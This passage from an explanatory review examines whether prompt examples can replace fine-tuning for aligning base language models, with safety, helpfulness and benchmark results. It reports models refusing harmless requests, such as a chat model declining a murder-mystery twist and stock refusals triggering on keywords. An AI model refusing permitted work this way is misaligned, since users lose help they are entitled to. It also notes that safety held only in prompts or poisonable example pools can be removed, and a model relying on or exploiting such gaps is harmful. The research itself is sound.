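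They also compared the dense retriever with ordinary fine-tuning on safe replies and with two other methods, Director and Self-Debias. Director trains the model to give toxic words a lower probability. Self-Debias uses what the model has already learned about toxic text to steer it away from such text, without further training. In the table, a second automatic measure estimates how many replies fitted the conversation, and the last column shows how often GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the method's replies over those of other systems.

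| Method | Judged safe | Fitted the conversation | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 57.8% | 88.0% | 42.9% |
| Ten retrieved examples | 77.6% | 87.0% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 74.2% | 73.5% | 41.9% |
| Self-Debias | 67.2% | 85.4% | 51.8% |
| Director | 79.8% | 72.0% | 43.0% |

Retrieval came within about two points of Director on safety, and its replies were much more relevant. One Director reply printed in the paper was "Your opinion is quite wrong." The safety ranking depends on the measure. Director led by eight points on Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, but retrieval was slightly ahead on two other classifiers. Meade and colleagues suspect that Perspective wrongly flags some good replies because it scores them without the rest of the conversation.

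On DiaSafety, human raters also found OPT-30B's replies more prosocial with ten retrieved examples than without them in 57% of comparisons, and less prosocial in 14%. Meade and colleagues conclude that making the replies safer didn't make them less engaging. That holds for DiaSafety, but on ProsocialDialog the raters found the unaided model more engaging, by 46% to 35%. Raters agreed so little about engagement that neither result is very firm.

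The models may have copied little more than the general manner of the replies. When Meade and colleagues shuffled the safe replies among the retrieved conversations, the models' responses were no less safe. A reply such as "it's wrong to think of anyone as inferior" suits many offensive remarks. Shuffling answers hurt results badly in the MT-Bench experiments on ordinary requests, where an answer such as a recipe fits only one question. Even a pool of ten conversations substantially reduced toxicity.

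A model can copy the gentle tone of its examples and still give a bad reply. In one printed exchange, a person mentions wanting to die, and OPT-6.7B with ten examples replies that it feels like a burden itself. Meade and colleagues measured only toxicity, in conversations of at most two exchanges, so their results don't show whether a model would decline a politely worded request for something dangerous.

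### What safety costs in helpfulness

Adding examples can make a model safer but slightly less helpful. When Lin and colleagues increased URIAL's examples from three to eight, Llama-2-7B's safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97. Helpfulness fell from 4.22 to 4.08 and depth from 3.88 to 3.68, with smaller drops in the other three scores. Only one of the five new examples was about safety, and the others, which covered maths, coding, poetry and a procedure, may have caused some of the losses. The answers also became about 10% shorter, which could explain the drop in depth. Lin and colleagues could have separated these effects by adding the safety example alone.

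The system prompt involves a similar trade-off. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it made the smallest Llama 2 model safer but less helpful. With the examples and Markdown in place, adding the system prompt raised the 13-billion-parameter model's safety score from 4.81 to 4.95 and barely lowered its helpfulness score, from 4.45 to 4.41. The largest model improved slightly on both. The trade-off may therefore arise partly because small models have more trouble pursuing several aims at once.

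The wording of the safety examples matters too. In RIDE, Hua and colleagues took 20 pairs from SORRY-Bench and measured their value impact, the average change in a judge model's score from adding an example. The original pairs raised the safety score by 1.93. GPT-4o then rewrote the answers in several styles. Only the style that refuses first and then offers useful information increased the effect, to 2.19. In one such pair, a pupil asks for insults to ruin a classmate's reputation. The answer declines, explains the harm of cyberbullying, and suggests talking to a teacher.

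Rewriting the same 20 answers to be longer, friendlier or more structured almost eliminated their effect on safety, leaving between 0.04 and 0.31. GPT-4o may have softened or removed the refusals while rewriting. A developer who restyles a whole pool of examples to make it more engaging should check that the refusals are still there.

The refusal style changed the other five scores by at most 0.13 compared with the original safety pairs. The larger drawback is that refusals take up space that ordinary examples could use. On average, an ordinary example in RIDE's best style raised helpfulness by 1.69, while a refusal raised it by only 0.51. Replacing an ordinary example with a refusal in a three-example prompt could therefore make the model less helpful.

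Most of these safety scores measure how a model handles harmful requests, so they don't measure whether it wrongly refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Fine-tuned models also do this. Lin and colleagues report that Llama-2-70b-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, measured this drawback in base models. They added two safety examples to the usual three in a URIAL prompt, one adapted from a longer URIAL prompt and one new. They tested three versions of the answers in these two examples: only a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", only the reasons for not helping, or both. Each cell in the table gives results for two sets of test requests.

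| Safety examples contain | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful requests answered | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless requests answered | Mistral-7B, harmful requests answered | Mistral-7B, harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 6% and 1% | 58% and 65% | 0% and 1% | 52% and 53% |
| Refusal and reasons | 4% and 3% | 52% and 65% | 0% and 4% | 49% and 48% |
| Reasons only | 6% and 6% | 81% and 84% | 0% and 4% | 72% and 68% |

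The harmless requests all resembled harmful ones, so the models would refuse harmless requests less often in everyday use. Removing the stock refusals from the examples made both models answer many more of the harmless requests tested, while harmful answers increased by at most three points compared with examples that gave both a refusal and reasons.

Fine-tuning experiments by Kim and Kim suggest that stock refusals teach a model to react to a word instead of what the user wants. When they added stock refusals only to the training answers for requests containing "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions with that word, such as where to shoot a good photo. It answered at least 88% of them when they added the refusals to answers for requests containing other words instead.

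Huang and colleagues found that adding a stock refusal to one of GPT-4's answers made Llama 2 safer. But they didn't test harmless requests that sound harmful, so the change may also have made the model refuse needlessly.

### Retrieving refusals and rules

Later work has extended Meade and colleagues' approach, which *RISA* (2026) lists among current ways to control refusals without changing a model's weights. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a pool of 50,000 harmful requests paired with safe replies. A model can write the replies. When people find a new way around a model's safeguards, the developer adds a few suitable refusals to the pool without retraining the model.

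Retrieval has a clear advantage here, because no short fixed prompt can contain an example for every kind of misuse. In one preliminary test, three assistant models gave harmful answers on average 53% of the time without examples, 41% with a fixed set of safety examples, and less than 10% with four examples that matched the kind of misuse. The retriever could usually find matching examples in the pool of 50,000 once the researchers had added just 8 to 16 of them.

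These models already had safety training, so the examples may have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse. It is unclear whether the examples would work as well on a base model. Chen and colleagues also report no loss of ordinary ability, but they measured this with coding, maths and exam questions. Few of those questions sound dangerous, so the tests would probably miss an increase in needless refusals.

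A program can also retrieve written rules instead of examples. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 107 safety rules in 21 categories, covering matters such as violence and privacy, and tested them on Qwen3 models, which reason before they answer. When the program retrieved rules for every request, the models tended to apply them where they didn't fit and refused harmless requests.

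Wang and colleagues then let the model decide when to look up a rule. The 8-billion-parameter model's safety rate rose from 68.9% with no safety instructions to 96.6%, but its rate of needless refusals also rose, from 5.1% to 22.7%. With a one-sentence reminder to follow the rules, the safety rate was 84.2% and the needless refusal rate was 12.7%. The model did well on both measures only after further training, with 99.0% safety and 4.3% needless refusals. Evidently, a model given the right rule can still misjudge whether it applies.

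### Who controls the examples

When safe behaviour comes from examples in the prompt, whoever controls the prompt controls that behaviour. The base model's weights contain no safeguards, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the safety examples. A company that hosts the model can add the examples itself and stop users from removing them, but the protection depends on the company including them in every prompt.

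An ordinary retriever may also fail to return a safety example when one is needed, as probably happened in Lin and colleagues' comparison with URIAL. A developer could avoid this by keeping one or two safety examples in every prompt and retrieving only the others, though these fixed examples would take up some space in the prompt.

Controlling the pool of demonstrations matters as much as controlling the prompt, because anyone who can add or edit demonstrations can change how the model answers similar requests. A pool that accepts contributions from the public therefore needs careful review. Honest contributors can cause problems too. Meade and colleagues warn that their crowdsourced examples may include some unsafe content, and that people from other cultures may disagree about what a good reply is.

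This dependence on examples also makes the behaviour easier to change. Han points out that one copy of the weights can serve requests with different alignment goals, even in the same batch. A company could therefore use more cautious examples in a service for children than in one for crime novelists, and correct either set without retraining the model.

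## Whether examples in the prompt can replace fine-tuning

The argument for leaving a model's weights alone starts from the superficial alignment hypothesis. The LIMA study proposed it in 2023, after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples had worked surprisingly well. The argument goes like this:

1. A base model has already learned the knowledge and skills that good answers need.
2. Alignment training mainly changes the style and format of its answers.
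3. A few examples in the prompt can convey a style and a format.
4. Examples in the prompt can therefore do the work of fine-tuning.

LIMA's result doesn't show that examples in a prompt are enough, because LIMA changed the model's weights. A base model could have all the knowledge it needs and still need training to behave like an assistant throughout a long conversation.

### Comparing two models token by token

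To find out what alignment training changes, Lin and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its fine-tuned version, Llama-2-7B-chat:

1. The fine-tuned model answers a request, always choosing its most likely token.
2. At each position in that answer, the base model receives the request and the answer so far, and ranks every possible next token.
3. The researchers look up where the fine-tuned model's token comes in the base model's ranking.

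Across 1,000 requests, 77.7% of the fine-tuned model's tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were in its top three. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. Tokens outside the top three were often words such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and the start of "Remember", which typically introduces a closing reminder. Most of the factual content was in tokens that both models ranked first. In one answer, these included "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the dog's weight and length.

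The base and fine-tuned models also differed less as the answer went on. After about five tokens, the token the fine-tuned model chose was on average within the base model's top five. That fits the earlier finding that a model does almost as well when its examples are removed after ten tokens.

Lin and colleagues regard this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the test favors the base model. At every position, the base model was given text written by the fine-tuned model, so it never had to recover from its own bad choices. Much of any text is also easy to predict once a sentence has begun. The 77.7% would be easier to interpret if we knew how often the base model's first choice matches the next token in an answer written by a person or an unrelated model.

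The remaining 7.8% of tokens still matter. A 200-token answer would have about 16 of them, and a single "sorry" at the start can turn a harmful answer into a refusal.

### When a few tokens decide the answer

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba measured how much a few tokens can matter by comparing the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The version trained with SimpleRL, a cautious recipe, had almost the same token probabilities as the base model at over 98% of positions. The version trained with DAPO, a stronger recipe, did so at over 83%.

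The team then let one model write the solution and swapped in the other model's token only where the two models' probabilities differed substantially. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition maths problems.

| Model writing the solution | Source of the swapped tokens | Share of tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
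| SimpleRL | Base | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Changing fewer than 4% of the tokens tripled the base model's accuracy. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader, and the words the models disagreed on included common function words. A word that seems purely stylistic can therefore lead to a different line of reasoning, so finding that the changed tokens are stylistic is weaker evidence that only the style has changed.

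Another result from the same study supports the claim that base models already have the ability. Even at positions where the base and trained models differed strongly, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Training mostly promoted tokens that the base model already ranked highly. But the experiment used the trained model to identify which tokens to promote, and it gives no reason to think that examples in a prompt could do the same. The pattern may also not extend to other kinds of training, since supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at many more positions.

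Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, describe such cases by separating "elicitation" from "creation". Because a language model gives almost every text some probability, they consider only what it can produce in a realistic number of attempts. Elicitation is training that makes the model produce such behaviour more reliably, and creation is training that lets it produce new behaviour in a realistic number of attempts.

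Elicitation can still cause a dramatic change. Let $p_0$ be the base model's probability for an answer, $q$ its probability after ideal reward training, $R$ the reward, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same request,

$$\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose $a$ starts out 100 times less likely than $b$, but its reward is higher by 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, $a$ ends up about 220 times more likely than $b$. A test score can therefore jump by a large amount even if the model had the ability all along.

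Li and Liu suggest that base models already produce much instruction-following, formatting and style reliably. They consider behaviour that requires long-term planning, tools or a series of unlikely steps much further out of reach. If they are right, examples should replace fine-tuning well for ordinary chat but poorly for long tasks. However, they present their categories as a diagnostic aid and don't offer a standard way to measure which behaviours are within reach.

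### Imitating a fine-tuned model

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, avoided the main weakness of the token comparison by letting base models write whole answers. They tested how closely Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B could imitate their own fine-tuned versions on 434 questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from LIMA. They measured similarity as the share of word stems that two answers $A$ and $B$ had in common, $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$.

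Prompts that retrieved the three most similar questions and their answers as examples produced responses closer to the fine-tuned model's than prompts with fixed examples did. People wrote the LIMA questions, but the fine-tuned model wrote the answers in the retrieved examples, so the test doesn't show how well human-written answers work. The test also measures resemblance to the fine-tuned model, which isn't the same as quality.

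The base model imitated Llama 2 Chat most closely when the prompt included a summary of the answer it was supposed to imitate. With these summaries, its answers to the LIMA questions had an overlap of 0.33 with Llama 2 Chat's. Llama 2 Chat's own answers to the same question had an overlap of 0.34 with each other. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

Lake and colleagues conclude that a base model can reproduce fine-tuned behaviour without training. They are right about what the model can write, but the summary in the prompt supplies the points to make, and choosing those points is a large part of answering well. Their main measure also uses the closest of five attempts, while a user normally sees one.

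Their other experiments suggest that fine-tuning, besides changing the tone, helps a model combine useful information in one answer. Asked what medicine to take for a cold, the base model recommended painkillers in one attempt and rest and fluids in another, and produced a block of data code in a third. The fine-tuned model combined the useful advice in a single answer. Alignment may therefore add little information, but it affects how much of that information each user gets. URIAL's fixed examples partly reproduced this effect. On the controversial questions, they raised Llama 2's depth score from 1.49 to 3.18 out of 5, compared with 4.48 for Llama 2 Chat, whose answers were about twice as long.

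### Defining "superficial"

Some of the disagreement about the hypothesis comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity. Given a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity of reaching score $\delta$ on a task $T$ is the length of the shortest program that does it:

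$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The program $P_\theta$ can use the model without counting it towards the program's length, but any prompt, training data or weight changes it contains do count. The hypothesis is then that many tasks which would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pre-trained model is available.

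Results from three 2025 models support the hypothesis under this definition. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, which without help solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of grade-school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%. Programs can be this short partly because the model helps to compress the text in them. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3 7B's BLEU score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4.

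The shortest useful programs were mostly prompts with examples, so examples can adapt a model with very little added information. But the gains from prompts were modest compared with those from longer programs. Programs that trained the model on a small dataset did better, and the longest ones stored new weights. On IFEval, a test of explicit instructions that code can check, the best scores took programs of slightly over ten million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes. That is tiny next to the terabytes used in pre-training, but far more than URIAL's 671-word prompt. Alignment can therefore be superficial, in the sense that it takes little information compared with pre-training, even if examples in a prompt can't replace fine-tuning.

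The definition also changes the debate with the hypothesis's critics. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) summarises a criticism from a 2024 study by Raghavendra and colleagues that style stops improving after about 100 training examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis should allow for a target score, because the highest scores on some tasks may require a lot of information. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since they don't specify how short the program or how high the score has to be.

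Another critic, Chen, retrained only a model's output layer in 2025 and found that this wasn't enough for reasoning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that knowledge can count as already present even if changing that layer alone doesn't make it accessible. When they tried Chen's method, it produced neither short programs nor high scores.

For fully fine-tuned versions of the models, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. SmolLM3's best maths score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to build into the weights what a developer would otherwise have to supply, although the fine-tuning data included the training sets for both the maths and the instruction tests, which probably explains some of the effect. All the measured lengths are upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

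### URIAL on a harder test

Lin and colleagues' results seemed to strongly support the remaining claim, that examples can convey what alignment training teaches. On just-eval-instruct, Mistral-7B with URIAL's three examples averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for the fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct. Llama 2 70B with URIAL also outscored Llama-2-70b-chat.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* compares URIAL with official fine-tuned versions on MT-Bench, where every request has a follow-up. Scores are out of ten.

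| Model | URIAL, first turn | Fine-tuned, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Fine-tuned, second turn | URIAL, average | Fine-tuned, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 | 6.13 | 8.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 | 6.40 | 8.74 |
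| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 | 7.71 | 8.52 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

URIAL beat fine-tuning on the first turn only with Llama 2 70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues used in their original study. It lost with all the other models, and the gaps for Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 were over two points on average. The favourable early results therefore seem to partly reflect the models available at the time. Developers' fine-tuning may have improved faster than base models' ability to learn from three examples.

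Most of the gap comes from follow-up questions. Llama 3 70B with URIAL was 1.25 points behind on the first turn and 3.42 behind on the second. GPT-4 was 1.00 behind on the first and 3.99 on the second. Two-turn examples can recover some of this loss. Even on first turns, the newest models in the table have a large gap of a point or more.

The GPT-4 comparison may be biased, because GPT-4 is also MT-Bench's usual judge and could favour its own writing. This bias is less likely to explain the result for Llama 3 70B.

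### Why decoding settings matter so much

URIAL's published scores also depend on the decoding settings. Lin and colleagues set the temperature to zero and used a repetition penalty of 1.15, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again. MT-Bench normally uses no such penalty and varies the temperature by topic.

With URIAL's settings, the base model Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without examples and 7.00 with URIAL's three examples. On this model, the examples added only about 0.4 points once the settings were right.

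The settings help because a base model gives some probability to many poor continuations. Suppose that at each step there is a 1% chance of sampling a token that takes the answer off course. Over 200 tokens, the chance of this happening at least once is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%.$$

At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely token. It can then get stuck in a loop, which the repetition penalty discourages.

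Fine-tuning and examples both make good continuations more likely, so the sampling settings matter less. The fine-tuned Mistral did about equally well at every temperature tested. The base model with URIAL was nearly as stable, except when it sampled from all possible tokens at a temperature of 1.

Han sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the large gain from examples may have come from preventing bad samples, which a lower temperature might have done without any examples. But changing the sampling settings isn't enough for every base model. Huang and colleagues also always chose the most likely token, and Llama 2 7B still did poorly when given only the request.

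### More examples, in the prompt or in training

Newer models have room for many more than three examples. In the same study that tested URIAL on MT-Bench, about 50 examples fitted into Mistral-7B v0.2's context window and more than 200 into Llama 3.1 8B's. The researchers added random examples from the model-written SkillMix collection. First-turn scores rose with 3, 10 and 20 examples, but there was no clear benefit beyond 30, and Llama did slightly worse beyond 100. Second-turn scores fell as the number of examples grew and ended up lower than with no examples, probably because all the examples were single exchanges.

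On other tasks, performance levels off later. *Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) tested how well models could sort online posts and search results into illegal promotions and harmless text. Accuracy stopped improving after about 16 to 32 examples, but when the models had to choose among 13 categories, it was still rising at 128. This may be because a model can pick up an assistant's style from a few answers but needs more examples to learn many fine distinctions.

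The MT-Bench study also used the same data for prompting and fine-tuning. This is a fairer test than comparing a few prompt examples with a company's whole training programme, or than Han's comparisons with Guanaco and Llama-2-chat. The study used 3 to 250 SkillMix examples for both methods, and up to 4,000 for fine-tuning alone.

On Mistral, prompting and fine-tuning had almost identical first-turn scores up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning kept improving. On Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better from 3 to 30 examples. Fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best result from prompting, which took 20 to 30. So it is sensible for a developer with a few dozen good examples and mostly single questions to answer to put the examples in the prompt.

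Fine-tuning did better than examples in the prompt on second turns with both models, even though its training examples were also single exchanges. With more data, the fine-tuned Mistral almost reached the official version's second-turn score. The model seems to imitate the pattern of the examples in its prompt, while training on the same examples taught it something that carried over to a longer conversation.

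These prompts used random examples, so the study doesn't show whether retrieved examples can replace fine-tuning. A developer with 4,000 examples could use a retriever to choose the ten most relevant for each request instead of fitting them all into the prompt. The fairest comparison would fine-tune a model on the whole pool and give a copy without fine-tuning examples retrieved from the same pool. It could also test whether performance with retrieval still levels off at 10 to 30 examples as the pool grows.

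### Knowledge, tools and conversation

How much of fine-tuning's effect examples can replace also depends on the task. Huang and colleagues compared Llama 2 base models, with and without URIAL, to Llama-2-chat on tests of factual knowledge (Natural Questions), tool use (T-Eval), conversation (MT-Bench) and following explicit instructions (IFEval). Scores are percentages except for MT-Bench, which is out of ten.

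| Test | 7B, bare | 7B, URIAL | 7B, chat | 70B, bare | 70B, URIAL | 70B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 30.7 | 27.5 | 18.6 | 42.2 | 34.3 | 29.4 |
| Tool use | not tested | 28.0 | 31.1 | not tested | 46.9 | 41.3 |
| Conversation | 2.24 | 3.35 | 5.71 | 3.46 | 5.34 | 6.31 |
| Explicit instructions | 26.5 | 20.6 | 41.5 | 30.9 | 31.1 | 45.5 |

The knowledge results are consistent with the claim that facts come from pre-training, since the bare base model did best and fine-tuning seemed to lower scores. However, an answer counted as correct only if the right fact appeared in its first sentence. A chat model that begins with a polite remark or some background could give the right fact later and still fail. The test shows that alignment can make facts appear later in an answer, which supports the claim less strongly than evidence that the model had lost those facts.

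On tool use, URIAL beat Llama-2-chat at 13 and 70 billion parameters but not at 7 billion, which is surprising because its three examples have nothing to do with tools. The result is fragile, though. Changing only the markers around the questions and answers lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 45.5% to 35.7%, and each test used just 100 cases. A model fine-tuned for tool use would also be harder to beat than Llama-2-chat.

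URIAL did worst on explicit instructions. At 7 billion parameters, adding the examples gave worse results than the request alone, and the chat model scored twice as high. This may be because the examples teach a fixed layout, so the model produces a friendly opening and a numbered list even when the user asks for something else.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset didn't solve this problem. The 7-billion-parameter model that Huang and colleagues trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples scored almost the same as the base model with URIAL, both in conversation and on explicit instructions (21.3%). At 70 billion parameters, URIAL scored higher in conversation, 5.34 against 4.68. Three examples in a prompt can therefore match fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, but in these tests neither method came close to Meta's full training.

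Both studies rank the chat model higher, but their exact scores differ. Huang and colleagues give Llama 2 70B with URIAL an MT-Bench average of 5.34, while the other study lists 7.11. Differences in set-up, such as Huang and colleagues' use of a compressed version of the model, may account for some of this gap.

### Newer models and longer tasks

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Tests on the newer Olmo3 and SmolLM3 show a similar pattern, in which prompts give a quick improvement and training gives a larger one. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026), the base models received four examples with correct answers, taken from the same tasks as the test questions. The fine-tuned models hadn't trained on those tasks, which gave prompting an advantage, but the best fine-tuning method still did better on every model and every measure.

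Newer base models from families other than Qwen may also have seen assistant-like text in pre-training. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that the training data of recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may contain other language models' output. If so, a base model's good behaviour is weaker evidence that ordinary human text alone can produce it.

For reasoning, the evidence seems to support the distinction between form and ability more than the idea that prompts can replace training. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, a small amount of supervised data was enough to teach a one-billion-parameter model the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning. Examples in a prompt might replace the supervised data, but there is little reason to expect them to replace the reinforcement learning.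 Examples can even reduce accuracy, as four worked examples did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The case for replacing fine-tuning is weakest for agents, which work through many steps and react to the results. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) say in *APTBench* that running base models on complete agent tasks isn't feasible because they struggle with complex instructions and many turns. Fine-tuning for agent tasks can also use far more text than fits in a prompt. In *Before They Can Solve* (2026), three base models were fine-tuned identically on 16.8 billion tokens, then solved 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. Llama 3.1's context window would hold less than a hundred-thousandth of that training text.

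Pre-training still mattered a great deal in that experiment. All three models had the same fine-tuning, so the 33-point spread must come from differences between the base models. Short tests before fine-tuning also ranked the base models in the same order as their final scores. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result fits the view that much of an agent's potential comes from pre-training. The result doesn't show that a prompt can bring out that potential.

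### What developers use examples for now

Examples in the prompt remain useful for measuring base models. A company partway through an expensive training run wants to know whether the model is on course, but full fine-tuning at every checkpoint to find out would be slow. Qin and colleagues turn successful agent runs into multiple-choice questions and short completions, such as choosing the next step of a plan or writing the next terminal command. Most of their prompts include three examples, mainly so that the model answers in a form a program can score.

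A base model's score on a general knowledge test is a poor predictor of how it will perform after fine-tuning. Qin and colleagues found six models whose base versions scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU but whose fine-tuned versions differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can fine-tune models by themselves, and its baseline for them to improve on is base models with examples in the prompt. Other developers assess base models with tests that don't require following instructions, as *Project Greenhouse* (2026) did with a newly trained model.

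Content moderation is a more direct practical use, because the categories change often and retraining takes time. Wu and colleagues put some labelled online posts and search-result texts from two earlier research projects in the prompt. This did about as well as fine-tuned classifiers with 22 times fewer labelled examples. For more than half of the 12 illegal categories, leaving out every example of the category lowered performance by less than 6%. But nearly all of the models had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the examples supplemented that training.

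In-context examples could also adapt an assistant's behaviour to each user, as Han suggested. Lake and colleagues also see in-context alignment as a way to personalise models and try out ideas quickly. Fine-tuning can do some of this too. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) trained one small model to answer the same request differently for adults and children. The 4,000 demonstrations combined requests from an existing Anthropic dataset with answers that GPT-5.1 wrote for each audience.

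Supervised fine-tuning produced answers that a judge model preferred to the original model's in 71.9% of decided comparisons for adults and 85.8% for children. Further reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that resembled the demonstrations, raised these figures to 80.1% and 91.5%. A single set of weights can therefore serve several audiences without any examples in the prompt, though changing the policy would require retraining. Examples in the prompt would be more flexible, but Wiliński and colleagues didn't test them, so it is unclear how much they would lower the quality of the answers.
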